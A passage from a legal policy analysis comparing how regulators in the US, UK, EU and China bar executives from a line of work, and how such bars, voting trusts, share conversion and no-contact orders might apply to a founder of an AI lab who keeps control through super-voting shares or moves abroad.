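China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has a broader ban. Under Article 66, if a company seriously breaks the law, officials can fine the people directly responsible up to 1 million yuan. Officials can also bar those people from being directors, supervisors, senior managers or heads of personal information protection at "relevant enterprises" for "a certain period". The law does not define either phrase, so officials have wide discretion over which companies a ban covers and how long it lasts.

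In the best-known case against technology leaders, China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in July 2022 for violating data and cybersecurity laws. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. No ban was announced, and both initially kept their posts. The regulator seems to have preferred fines to removing the leaders of a large technology company, even though it faced few legal constraints.

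China's Cybersecurity Law bars people punished for endangering network security, for example by breaking into networks or supplying tools for it, from jobs in cybersecurity management and key network operations. The ban lasts five years after an administrative penalty from the police and for life after a criminal one. The amended law that took effect in January 2026 added a general article on AI but appears to have left this ban unchanged. The ban is better suited to hackers than to executives, and there is no well-known use of it against the head of a large technology company.

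### Why a reactor is easier to define than software

Of these powers, only the FTC's has clearly kept the head of a software company out of a line of work. The powers differ in their definitions as well as their results.

| Power | Forbidden work | What sets the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| NRC order | Any involvement in NRC-licensed activities | Whether the work takes place under an NRC licence |
| US health exclusion | Supplying anything that federal health programmes pay for, including management | Where the money comes from |
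| FTC order against Zuckerman | Offering, promoting, selling or advertising surveillance products | What the product does |
| NIS2, Article 32(5)(b) | Managerial functions at one company | The company and the level of the job |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | Senior posts at "relevant enterprises" | Officials' reading of the phrase |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Cybersecurity management and key network operations | The type of job |

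The NRC's definition leaves the least doubt when applied, because an employer knows whether it has a licence and which of its work depends on it. Each ban can be short because the regulator has already decided which activities require a licence, so nobody has to judge whether a task is "nuclear".

A barred engineer also cannot secretly start a second reactor, because reactors are large, sit at known addresses, take years to build and need fuel that governments track.

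Software has none of these advantages. An app that lets parents track a child's phone may have almost the same code as one that lets a man track his former partner. The apps differ in who installs them, whether the person being tracked knows, and how the seller advertises them. A ban on all monitoring apps would also cover honest products, but a seller could get around a ban on secret monitoring by adding a small notice.

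A ban on AI work is harder still to define because the same model can write software, tutor students or help plan a cyberattack. A ban based on what a product does would cover nearly everything a general model can do. It makes more sense to base the ban on the process of building the model, most obviously the training run. The largest runs need huge data centres, so like reactors they depend on large physical facilities.

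A regulator could require a licence for training that uses more than a set amount of computing power. But training methods improve, so a threshold that covers only the most capable models this year may miss equally capable ones later. A team can also do dangerous work without a large training run, by taking a model that someone else has trained and giving it new abilities with far less computing power. And unlike a reactor, a trained model is a file that people can copy.

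Supporting work also makes a ban's scope hard to set. An engineer who makes chips run more efficiently contributes to every later training run, including those at other companies. A ban that covers this work covers much of the computer industry, but if the ban leaves it out, a barred founder could run a company that supplies the same service to their old lab.

### Research, advice, investment and publication

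If an AI ban used the NRC's phrase "in any other way engaging", it would stop a barred leader from doing even junior technical work on a licensed training run. That may be too strict for someone whose fault was lying to a regulator, since junior researchers do not file safety reports. Limiting the ban to directing and supervising would be fairer, but investigators would have to find out who actually made the decisions. Neither version would cover small university experiments if they did not need a licence.

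The health rules are most useful on advice, because they cover strategic planning and unpaid help, so a founder could not avoid them by claiming to be a volunteer. For an AI lab, a ban on advice would have to cover private conversations with the new chief executive about what to train next. Such a ban would be easy to write but hard to enforce, especially if the two were old friends.

None of these US powers directly forbids owning shares. The health rules come closest, since the inspector general may exclude a provider if an excluded person owns 5% or more of it. The example lab's founder owns 11%. Under a similar rule for AI, the lab could lose its licence or its government contracts unless the founder sold more than half of those shares. This would put pressure on the company without the government seizing anything, though a founder with 55% of the votes could choose to keep the shares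 and let the lab lose its licence or contracts.

Publication is the hardest activity to ban. The SpyFone order restricts selling and promoting a product, and it would not obviously stop Zuckerman from publishing an article on how phone tracking works. A barred AI leader could publish a new training method, and their old lab could use it immediately. An American court would be very reluctant to forbid such a paper in advance, because the First Amendment strongly protects speech from prior restraint.

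Releasing a model openly both publishes information and supplies a product. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but the ruling does not settle how courts would treat a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A government would have a stronger case for stopping a barred leader from releasing a dangerous model's weights than for stopping them from explaining how they built it.

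## Founders who keep control without holding office

In their standard form, the bars described so far do not affect a person's shares, so a founder can resign as chief executive, leave the board and still decide what the company does. UK disqualification law addresses this mainly by treating some hidden controllers as directors. That works fairly well against someone who gives secret instructions, but much less well against someone who only votes their shares.

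### What a founder can do after resigning

Votes are usually a founder's most powerful tool. Vince McMahon retired as chairman and chief executive of the wrestling company WWE in July 2022, while its board was investigating his conduct. He held no office but still had about 81% of the votes. In January 2023 he used them to remove three directors and put himself and two former executives on the board, and within a week he was executive chairman. A barred founder could not join the board but could use the same votes to elect friends to it.

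Under Delaware law, shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason, and can often do so quickly, in writing, without calling a meeting. A company's charter can slow them down, for example by letting shareholders replace only a third of the board each year.

The founder of the example lab owns 11% of the shares. Each of the founder's shares carries ten votes, and every other share carries one. If the lab had 100 shares, the founder's 11 would carry 110 votes and the other 89 would carry 89, giving the founder about 55% of the vote.

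| Founder's holding | Votes per founder share | Founder's votes | Other votes | Founder's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10 | 110 | 89 | 55.3% |
| 11% | 1 | 11 | 89 | 11.0% |
| 9% | 10 | 90 | 91 | 49.7% |
| 5% | 10 | 50 | 95 | 34.5% |

The last two rows assume that shares drop to one vote each when the founder sells them, as charters usually provide. At ten votes a share, a founder with more than one-eleventh of the shares has a majority of the votes, so the founder could sell about a sixth of their shares and keep control. Even a founder with 5% of the shares could win an election for directors if the holders of half the other shares did not vote.

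Founders can also keep control through their financial ties to a company. Eddie Lampert stepped down as chief executive of the American retailer Sears when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2018, but his hedge fund was its largest shareholder and a major lender. In 2019 the fund bought most of what was left of the business. A founder who had lent money to a lab could demand repayment if the new management changed course, and one who owned the lab's data centres could refuse to renew the lease.

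A founder can also keep control through a parent company. The founder elects directors to the example lab's Delaware parent, and those directors can tell the UK subsidiary's directors what to do, so the founder may never need to speak to anyone in Britain.

Control through advice and personal authority leaves the least evidence. A researcher who has worked for a founder for ten years may phone them to ask which experiment to run next and treat the answer as a decision. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, which shows how strong this kind of authority can be.

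### De facto directors

UK law's classification of founders who control a company without holding office matters mainly when the government wants to disqualify someone whom no company ever appointed as a director. It matters less once a disqualification order is in force, because the order bans the person from taking part in management, directly or indirectly.

The leading case on de facto directors is the UK Supreme Court's *Holland (Respondent) v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs (Appellant)* (2010). Michael Holland and his wife ran a business that handled the tax affairs of contractors, mostly in information technology. They set up 42 trading companies, each with the same company as its only director. Holland was a director of that company and made the decisions. The 42 companies paid dividends without setting aside enough for corporation tax, and when they failed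 they owed about £3.5 million. The tax authority argued that Holland was a de facto director of all 42 companies and should compensate them.

He won by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that he had acted only as a director of the company that served as the other companies' director, and that the law had to treat these companies as separate. UKSC Blog summarises the ruling as requiring a de facto director to assume responsibility and be part of the company's governing structure. Lord Walker, dissenting, thought that anyone who takes all the important decisions and makes sure others carry them out is acting as a director.

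Lord Walker's view would better support a case against a controlling founder, but the majority's view is the law. Although Parliament has since dealt with Holland's arrangement by requiring every company to have at least one human director, the majority's reasoning still helps a founder who acts only as a shareholder or only as a director of the parent.

The Supreme Court discussed two earlier cases that support the same conclusion. In Re Richborough Furniture, a consultant had negotiated with a company's creditors and done part of a finance director's job. The judge decided he was not a de facto director and said that a person deserves the benefit of the doubt if they might have been acting as a shareholder or consultant. In Secretary of State v Hall, a man owned and controlled a company that served as another company's director, but he had done nothing to direct the second company himself.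 The court held that having the power to direct a company was not enough to make him a de facto director.

The government would therefore need evidence of what the founder did. In Secretary of State v Tjolle, the judge considered whether the company presented the person as a director, whether the person had proper information such as management accounts, and whether they had to make major decisions. At a lab, equivalent evidence might be that the founder received confidential test results before the board did, or that the lab released models only after the founder agreed.

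### Shadow directors

A shadow director usually denies being a director, so a court has to decide whether the appointed directors are accustomed to following that person's instructions.

In Secretary of State v Deverell, the government wanted to disqualify two men who had worked as consultants to a failed travel company. According to Vistra's *The Deverell case*, the trial judge thought someone was a shadow director only if the board did as it was told and exercised little or no independent judgement. In 2000 the Court of Appeal rejected that narrow test and found that both men were shadow directors. The directors' obedience does not have to be mechanical, according to the summary in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another*, so they can think about what a shadow director wants and still be following instructions.

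The court also held that advice can count as direction. According to the law firm CMS, the basic test is whether the person has real influence over the company's affairs, and influence over its core activities is enough. A founder who left finance and hiring to others but decided what a lab trained and released could easily meet that test.

A founder can still fall outside the definition of a shadow director in several ways. Under *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others*, all the directors, or at least a consistent majority, must be in the habit of following the person, so a founder who controls only the chief executive is not a shadow director if the rest of the board makes up its own mind. A habit also takes time to form, so a new board that has followed one instruction may not yet be "accustomed" to doing so.

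Lenders also have some protection. In Re PFTZM (1995), representatives of a major creditor attended a struggling company's management meetings, but the court did not treat them as shadow directors because they were protecting the creditor's interests and the company could have refused their terms. A founder who leases data centres to a lab would make the same argument about conditions in the lease.

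### Sections 8ZA and 8ZD

Parliament tried to fill some of these gaps in 2015 by adding two powers to the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986*. They let a court disqualify someone whose instructions led a director to misbehave. Section 8ZA applies when the director, whom the Act calls "the main transgressor", was disqualified under section 6 after an insolvency or dissolution. Section 8ZD applies when the director was disqualified under section 8 in a public interest case.

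These powers are wider than the shadow director test because the government only has to show that any of the conduct behind one director's disqualification resulted from that director following the person's instructions. It does not have to prove that directors followed the instructions habitually or that most of the board did. Both powers allow disqualification for up to 15 years, and section 8ZA sets a minimum of two years.

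Suppose the example lab's founder had left the UK subsidiary's board and then told a remaining director to send the regulator false results. That one instruction could be enough to disqualify the founder under section 8ZD. The founder might not be a shadow director, because the other directors knew nothing about the instruction.

The main weakness is that the court cannot disqualify the founder until it has disqualified the director or the Secretary of State has accepted an undertaking from that director. If the director fights the case for years, the founder benefits from the delay. A director who wants a shorter disqualification may well sign an undertaking early and give evidence against the founder, but one who is still loyal to the founder, or whose legal costs the founder is paying, may not.

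The Secretary of State has more freedom if the founder is willing to settle. He or she can accept an undertaking from the founder before the director has signed one, provided the director's conduct also appears to justify an undertaking. This is little help against a founder with the money and motive to go to court.

Both powers exempt a person whose only influence was advice given in a professional capacity, which plainly covers a lawyer or accountant. A founder might try to use the exemption by setting up a consultancy and charging the lab for scientific advice. A court would probably look at whether the lab was free to reject the advice, and an order would not count as advice just because it was given under a consultancy contract.

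The powers also apply only when a director follows the founder's instructions. If the founder tells the head of testing, who is not a director, to change a result, neither section applies unless a director was also following the founder's instructions.

### Whether voting counts as managing

A disqualified person who votes to elect directors is very probably not taking part in management. English law treats a vote as part of the property in a share, and shareholders may generally vote in their own interests. The 1986 Act does not require a disqualified person to give up shares or votes. But no well-known case decides how far a disqualified majority shareholder can go, and the Act's ban on taking part in management "directly or indirectly" leaves room for argument.

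Whether a founder's vote counts as management may depend on what the vote decides. Under the standard rules for British companies, shareholders with 75% of the votes can direct the board to take a particular action. Voting to make a lab start a specific training run looks much more like management than voting for a director. The same is true of approving or rejecting each annual budget under an investor agreement that requires the founder's consent, because the budget is one of the main decisions in the company.

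A founder can also use the power to remove directors as a threat. Suppose a founder lawfully votes out two directors who refused to release a model, then tells their successors what to do about the next one. If the new directors obey because they expect to lose their seats if they refuse, they may become accustomed to following the founder's instructions, which would make the founder a shadow director.

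American law makes a similar distinction between owning and managing a company, but a controlling shareholder owes the company some duties. In 2024 a Delaware judge held, in a case about the retailer Sears Hometown, that a controlling shareholder must not use votes to harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. The judge still accepted that the controlling shareholder, Lampert, had acted reasonably when he removed two directors who supported a plan he opposed. The duty protects the company and its investors, so a member of the public endangered by a lab's model could not rely on it.

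Federal securities law goes further when there has been fraud. Anyone who controls a company can be liable for its violations unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violations. If a barred founder told the new chief executive to deceive investors, the SEC could bring a new case against the founder without having to show that the founder held any post.

It would be harder to show that the founder had breached an existing officer-and-director bar. In SEC v. Prince (2013), the SEC argued that Gary Prince, a convicted fraudster with a senior job at a satellite technology company, was in effect one of its executive officers. The judge disagreed because Prince, though influential, did not make the company's policy.

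### Crispin Odey

Crispin Odey is the clearest recent example of a founder using votes against his own managers. He founded the British hedge fund firm Odey Asset Management in 1991 and was its majority owner. By the end of 2021 he was no longer chief executive, although he still managed several of its funds. The partners had given an executive committee sole responsibility for running the firm.

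The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2025) describes how he stopped that committee from disciplining him. The committee had already investigated complaints of sexual harassment, concluded that he had behaved inappropriately towards several female staff, and given him a final written warning in February 2021. That autumn it began to suspect that he had broken the terms of the warning. It called him to a disciplinary hearing and, at his request, postponed it to 6 January 2022. When the committee tried to plan for his possible dismissal, he threatened to close the firm.

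On 24 December 2021 Odey used his majority to remove every member of the committee and appointed himself its only member. The job required FCA approval, but he relied on a rule that lets an unapproved person cover an unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks. He postponed the hearing indefinitely on the day it was due, saying he could not judge his own case impartially.

In a letter to the firm's members, he gave a different reason for removing the committee, saying that the FCA had put it under undue pressure, according to Mishcon de Reya, a law firm.

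In January he chose two new members for the committee and left it himself. After a further allegation in March, his appointees suggested safeguards that included having him work from home. He resisted and said he would consider winding down the firm. On 31 March he removed both members as well, and he ran the committee alone until July. According to the FCA, the disciplinary hearing took place on 29 November 2022, almost a year late.

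The firm closed in 2023 after the Financial Times published new allegations of sexual harassment and assault, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Odey disputed the allegations. The FCA's case concerned his interference with the firm's governance. In March 2025, the FCA decided to fine him £1,835,200 and ban him from all regulated work.

Crispin Odey challenged his FCA ban in the Upper Tribunal and lost. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Crispin Odey ban* (2026) announced the result on 14 September. *Crispin Odey fails to overturn FCA ban* (Brearley, 2026) reports that the judges upheld all five of the FCA's allegations and agreed that each showed a lack of integrity. They also found that he had threatened FCA staff and had no insight into what he had done wrong. They reduced his fine to £1.53 million.

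The ruling shows that a regulator can treat the use of votes as misconduct, even when company law permits each vote. But the FCA's conduct rules apply to people who work in authorised firms, and they covered Odey because he was also a fund manager. They would not have covered him if he had only owned the firm. The case also took almost five years from the first dismissals to the judgment, by which time the firm had gone.

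An AI law could forbid owners, whether or not they work at the lab, from removing managers in order to stop a safety investigation. It could also require a lab to tell the regulator before removing whoever is responsible for safety reports. The FCA's rules required at least two suitable people to manage Odey's firm, so his takeover put the firm in breach. A similar minimum for labs would let the regulator act at once, without proving anyone's motive.

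### Four American cases

Martin Shkreli kept much of his influence over his drug company after he left office and went to prison. He founded Turing, later Vyera, which in 2015 raised the price of Daraprim, a treatment for a dangerous parasitic infection, from $17.50 to $750 a tablet. He resigned as chief executive that December after his arrest on unrelated fraud charges, and he went to prison in 2017. He remained the largest shareholder in Vyera's parent company and continued to discuss its business with executives, partly on a smuggled phone.

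The FTC and seven states sued Martin Shkreli and his company, Vyera Pharmaceuticals, for illegally keeping cheaper versions of Daraprim off the market. In January 2022, federal judge Denise Cote ordered him to pay $64.6 million and banned him for life from the drug industry. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The ban covers taking part in the industry in any capacity, which makes sense because he had already shown that he could influence a company from prison.

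In July 2022, two months after leaving prison, Shkreli announced a venture called Druglike, which was to offer software for the early stages of drug discovery. The FTC asked for information to check whether this breached the ban. In January 2023 it asked the judge to hold him in contempt, complaining that he had neither cooperated nor paid. Shkreli maintained that Druglike was a software business, not a drug company. There is no reported ruling that Druglike itself breached the ban. A barred AI founder could make a similar argument about a company that sold testing tools to labs.

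Michael Milken, who built the market for high-risk "junk" bonds, pleaded guilty to six felonies in 1990, and the next year the SEC barred him from the securities industry for life. He then worked as a consultant. The SEC later alleged that he had gone beyond consulting and acted as a broker in two large deals: the phone company MCI's investment in Rupert Murdoch's News Corp, and News Corp's purchase of a television group.

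In 1998 Milken settled for $47 million without admitting wrongdoing. About $42 million was fees he had earned, and the rest was interest. Repaying the proceeds leaves a person roughly as well off as before, so it is a weak deterrent for someone as rich as Milken. Repayment also cannot undo the advice. If a barred founder told a lab how to fix a failed training run, the lab would keep the improved model even if the founder repaid all the fees.

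Steven Cohen stayed in business by investing his own money. His hedge fund firm, SAC Capital, pleaded guilty to insider trading in 2013 and agreed to stop managing money for outsiders. Cohen turned it into Point72, a family office (a firm that invests one family's wealth) that managed roughly $10 billion, most of it his. In January 2016 he settled SEC claims that he had failed to supervise a trader who went to prison. The settlement barred him until 2018 from supervising funds that managed outsiders' money.

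The bar served its purpose of protecting outside investors. But Cohen did much the same work throughout, with many of the same staff, and Point72 reopened to outside investors in 2018. A rule designed for AI would also need to cover work the founder funds personally, because the source of funding doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, had to leave its management but was not required to sell his shares. In November 2023 he pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, and Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion. He resigned as chief executive and was replaced by Richard Teng, a senior executive and former regulator. Zhao also promised to take no part in running the business until three years after the appointment of an outside monitor. He kept his shares, which Forbes estimated at about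 90% of the company.

Zhao served four months in prison in 2024. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, well before the three-year restriction was due to end. The pardon probably ended the restriction, because it came from a plea agreement in a criminal case, though Binance's own settlements with US agencies were separate. That December the company made Yi He, a co-founder and Zhao's partner, joint chief executive with Teng. Nobody has shown that Zhao directed Binance through either of them, but his stake was so large that he would have had little need to do so.

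A ban that rests on a criminal plea may not outlast a presidential pardon. A president can pardon federal crimes but cannot cancel a purely civil order that way. When Trump pardoned Milken in 2020, the SEC's bar stayed in force. An AI regulator that wanted a settlement to last would do better to put the ban in a separate civil order, even if the founder was also pleading guilty.

### Remedies that reduce control

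The simplest way to remove the extra votes attached to super-voting shares is to convert them into ordinary ones, as Elizabeth Holmes agreed to do. The example lab's founder would fall from 55% of the votes to 11% without losing any shares. The other shareholders could then elect an independent board. Many charters let holders convert their shares at any time, so a founder who agreed to this in a settlement would not need anyone else's consent.

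Converting a founder's super-voting shares into ordinary shares is usually permanent, which makes it a heavy addition to a three-year bar. If two founders hold super-voting shares, converting one founder's shares also gives the other more power. The directors the founder chose stay in place until they are replaced, so an order would have to require a prompt election. Otherwise, those directors could run the lab for another year.

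A voting trust suits a temporary bar because the founder keeps the shares and any dividends while trustees cast the votes. In 1960 lenders refused to finance new jets for the airline TWA unless Howard Hughes put his company's stake of about 78% into a ten-year voting trust. The lenders chose two of the three trustees, and TWA's new managers were independent enough to sue Hughes the following year. He never regained control, but he received about $546 million when he sold the shares in 1966.

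A court or regulator should choose the trustees and tell them to elect directors independent of the founder. Trustees normally have to act for the trust's beneficiary, who here would be the founder. Unless the order said otherwise, they might feel obliged to vote for whatever raised the share price, including the strategy that caused the trouble. The founder's votes would return when the trust ended, so the regulator would need to decide beforehand whether that should happen automatically.

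A forced sale of the founder's shares is the most severe option. UK financial regulators can object to an existing owner of an authorised firm, suspend the votes attached to the shares and ask a court to order a sale. No equivalent power exists for AI labs in general. Legislators could create one, but a founder would challenge it as an excessive interference with property, and a court would ask why a conversion or voting trust was not enough.

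A sale would also give the founder cash to start a competitor, unless an industry bar prevented it. If the example lab were worth $300 billion, an 11% stake would be worth about $33 billion before tax. A forced sale is therefore much more useful alongside a bar that covers AI work at any company. The buyer matters as well, because a friend of the founder or a foreign government might be a worse owner.

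None of these three remedies stops the founder from phoning people at the lab. A no-contact term can forbid the founder to discuss the lab's research, staffing or strategy with anyone who works there. It is easier to enforce than a ban on management because investigators need to prove only that the conversation took place, not that it influenced anyone. The term could also bind the lab, so that an employee who took the founder's call would have to report it.

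When ExxonMobil bought the oil company Pioneer in 2024, it agreed to an FTC order not to give Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, a board seat or an advisory role. A change of leadership at the FTC led it to set the order aside in 2025, so even an order that a company has accepted may not last. A founder can also get around a ban on advice by passing messages through relatives or former colleagues. A complete ban on contact could be dangerous at first, because the founder may know about faults in a model that nobody has written down. An order could allow supervised conversations for a handover period of a few months.

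Someone has to check whether people follow these terms. A monitor with access to board papers, training plans and internal messages could notice if the lab's decisions kept matching the founder's public statements, or if staff were waiting for approval from someone outside the company. Musk's settlement with the SEC gave a similar job to Tesla itself. An outside monitor is more credible, though companies usually pay their monitors and may hope to influence them.

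A monitor at the lab would not have access to the founder's private phone, and would need enough technical knowledge to recognise important decisions. The monitor also could not punish anyone. If the regulator ignored the monitor's reports, or the government ended the arrangement early, the founder could resume control.

For the example lab, a voting trust would be the best starting point if the founder's bar lasted about five years. It would remove the founder's 55% of the votes immediately and return them later, which makes it easier to defend in court than a sale. The order would also need a no-contact term covering training and safety decisions, since the trust would not stop researchers who still want the founder's opinion from asking for it. Conversion would make more sense if the bar were permanent.

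## Leaders and companies in other countries

A voting trust or a no-contact term works only if a court can punish the founder for ignoring it, and a founder who moves abroad may be beyond that court's reach. Under the three main powers to bar people, a court can generally bar a foreigner for conduct abroad, and the bar sometimes covers work for foreign companies, but other countries hardly ever enforce it.

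### Foreigners and conduct abroad

The leading British case is Re Seagull Manufacturing (No 2), from 1993. Mary Arden, later a UK Supreme Court judge, held that a court can disqualify a person of any nationality for conduct anywhere in the world. She reasoned that the 1986 Act covers some foreign companies, whose directors will often live and work abroad. She added that modern communications let someone run a company in a way that affects people in Britain without going there. A lab's chief executive in San Francisco, for example, can change a product for users in London the same day.

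In *Official Receiver v Stojevic & Anor* (2007), a High Court case, Zvonko Stojevic, who lived and worked in Austria, admitted that he had been a shadow director of an English company. He argued that an English court could not disqualify him because his main interests were in Austria. The judge followed *Seagull* and rejected the argument.

Proving the case may be harder than starting it, because one court's findings are not generally evidence in a later case between different parties. The Court of Appeal applied that rule to a section 8 disqualification in 2003. If an American court had found that a founder lied, the Secretary of State might have to prove the lie again in London, with witnesses and documents that were mostly in California.

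The FCA's power also covers people of any nationality, wherever they live. Jes Staley, for example, is American.

The SEC can sue over a fraud only if the fraud has a link to the United States. Since 2010, Congress has let it sue over foreign share dealings if someone took significant steps in the fraud in the United States, or if the fraud had a foreseeable and substantial effect there. Carlos Ghosn, the former head of the Japanese carmaker Nissan, accepted a ten-year officer-and-director bar in September 2019. He neither admitted nor denied the SEC's accusation that he had hidden more than $140 million of his pay and retirement benefits from investors.

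### Which foreign companies a bar covers

A UK disqualification order covers a foreign company only if a British court could wind it up. To do that, courts require the company to have a sufficient connection with Britain, such as assets or business there. A Delaware company with a London office and British creditors would probably qualify, but it is uncertain whether a company would qualify if it only sold online subscriptions to British customers.

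Under section 2 of the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986*, the High Court can disqualify someone over a crime connected with a foreign company that no British court could wind up. But the order would not cover that company, so its founder could be disqualified and still be free to run it.

FCA prohibition orders apply only to British regulated finance. Staley's order would not prevent him from running a bank in New York, though an American employer or regulator might well count it against him.

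The SEC's bar reaches furthest of the three because it depends on where a company's shares are listed. A barred person cannot be a director or officer of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models, because its shares trade in New York. That person could run DeepSeek, which is private. They could probably also run Zhipu or MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, since a Hong Kong listing does not by itself require a company to report to the SEC.

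### Limited recognition between countries

Courts do not generally enforce another country's penalties or regulatory orders, but they sometimes help recover money. In SEC v Manterfield (2009), the English Court of Appeal upheld a freeze on a defendant's assets in England because the SEC meant to return the money to investors. A bar does not return money to anyone, so an English court would be much less willing to enforce one.

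Recognition of a disqualification order therefore needs legislation, even between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, which have separate disqualification laws that recognise each other's orders. In other countries, the effect of an order depends on local law. The Insolvency Service makes this point in its staff manual about bankrupts, who may face separate restrictions in the country where a company is registered.

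Grassinger (2017) compared several countries' rules in *Internationalisation of the Directors Disqualification Regime*. An Irish court may disqualify someone who has been disqualified in another country if the same facts would have justified disqualification in Ireland. Until a court does so, the person can become a director but must declare the foreign disqualification. Singapore disqualifies people convicted anywhere of fraud or dishonesty punishable by at least three months in prison, but a foreign civil bar would not meet that test. Austria had no comparable rules at the time, but has since introduced some for people convicted of certain crimes.

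Australia's companies regulator can ask a court to disqualify someone whom a foreign country has already disqualified from running companies, under section 206EAA of the Corporations Act. The court must be satisfied that the disqualification is justified, and it chooses the period. The section covers only countries that the government has prescribed. New Zealand seems to be the only one, so Australia would not recognise a British or American bar this way.

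EU Directive 2019/1151 requires every member state to have rules on disqualifying directors and to answer other members' questions about whether a person is disqualified. The answer need not give the reasons for the disqualification or its length. A member state may refuse to appoint a director who is disqualified in another member state, but it does not have to. Britain is outside the arrangement because it has left the EU.

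Securities regulators cooperate mainly by sharing evidence. More than 120 of them, including the SEC, the FCA and China's securities regulator, have signed a memorandum under which they can ask each other for bank records, details of share ownership and witness statements. The memorandum is not legally binding, and a regulator can refuse a request that is against its own country's public interest. It does not commit regulators to enforce each other's bars. Under American law, however, a foreign financial regulator's ban on working as a stockbroker can also disqualify a person from working for an American broker.

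All of this would help a government find out that another country had barred a lab leader, but almost none of it would require the government to act.

### Part 40 of the Companies Act 2006

Since 2006, Britain has had the means to deal better with people disqualified abroad. The official notes to *Part 40* of the Companies Act describe the gap that Parliament had in mind. Someone disqualified in another country can form a British company, appoint themselves its director and run it in Britain, or even in the country that disqualified them. An AI founder under an SEC bar could do this as long as the British company did not report to the SEC.

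Part 40 lets the Secretary of State close the gap by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament would have to approve. The regulations could disqualify people automatically or let a court decide case by case. They could also make it a crime to breach the disqualification and make anyone who did so liable for the company's debts. Under the Act's text, *Company directors* (2024), the British disqualification would have to end when the foreign one did.

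No minister had used the power by March 2017, according to Grassinger, and there is no sign that one has since. The government considered using it about a decade ago and commissioned research on other countries' systems. Respondents to its consultation supported regulations in principle, provided disqualification was not automatic, according to CMS's *Disqualification of directors due to actions abroad*. Parliament then created section 5A, which covers foreign convictions but not civil bars. None of the eleven changes the UK government proposed in 2026 concerns recognition of foreign bars.

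Using Part 40 of the Companies Act 2006 would be one of the easiest improvements to make, because Parliament has already passed the Act. It would help only with British companies, but a barred American founder could no longer easily start again in Britain.

### The American rule on Chinese chipmaking

The United States has shown that it can bar its citizens from certain kinds of work in other countries. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted how "US persons" could support advanced chipmaking in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies formed in the United States, and anyone physically in the country.

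These people need a licence to support the development or production of certain chips at Chinese factories. The original limits covered logic chips made with processes of roughly 16 nanometres or less and the more advanced kinds of memory. Support includes servicing a machine or arranging for someone else to supply one. A deliberate violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

The rule restricts a person's technical work for a foreign company whatever their title, which none of the three main powers can do. But it is not a personal bar, because it names no individuals and does not depend on an allegation of misconduct.

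Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, reportedly told American engineers in China to stop development work, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC reportedly asked American employees in important technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. No reliable public count exists of how many left.

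Gerald Yin, who founded AMEC, a Chinese maker of chipmaking tools, continued to lead it. AMEC's annual report had listed him as American, but in April 2025 it listed him as a Chinese national. A founder has more reason to change nationality than to give up the company, and the rule seems to have worked best on employees, whose employers could quickly move them to other duties.

In 2023 the Commerce Department exempted Americans working for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company owned most of the business. The rest of the rule appears to still be in force. In May 2025 the department warned that Americans might also need a licence to help train AI models for Chinese organisations if they knew that the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A ban on leading AI development abroad could use the same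 structure, but it would have to define the forbidden work without relying on the customer's military purpose.

### Sanctions

Financial sanctions restrict both the sanctioned person and everyone who deals with them. If Britain freezes someone's assets, British citizens and companies anywhere in the world need a licence to handle that person's money. American sanctions can be more damaging because so many banks, cloud services and software suppliers are American. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in 2025, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts.

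Britain can now ban people it sanctions from running companies. According to the government's guidance, *Director disqualification sanctions*, the ban covers British companies and foreign ones with a sufficient connection to Britain. It forbids essentially the same management work as a disqualification order, and breaching it carries the same maximum prison term, but the Insolvency Service can license exceptions.

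The ban has no fixed end. A minister imposes it and no court has to find the person unfit, so a government could act within days against a founder who had already left the country.

Finding a legal basis for sanctions is difficult. Britain imposes sanctions under regulations with particular purposes, such as responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine or to cyberattacks. Lying to a safety regulator fits none of these purposes, so ministers would have to make new regulations. American sanctions rest on powers to deal with foreign threats, which makes them awkward to use against an American founder. Sanctions are also a very severe response to one false report, since they can stop a person from paying rent.

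### Exit bans and the founders of Manus

An exit ban stops a person from leaving a country. It does not forbid any kind of work, but it keeps the person where the authorities can question, pressure or prosecute them.

China used one in 2026 against the founders of Manus, which makes AI agents that browse the web and write reports. The company behind Manus started in China in 2022. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December.

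Although Manus had moved to Singapore, Chinese regulators ordered it and Meta to undo their deal in April 2026, and Meta cut off Manus's access to its internal data systems at the start of June, as The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported. In August the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift its travel ban on Manus's founders. The chief executive, Xiao Hong, had told staff that he expected to return to Singapore soon, according to Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. Jornal Económico's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) linked the end of the ban to the cancelled sale.

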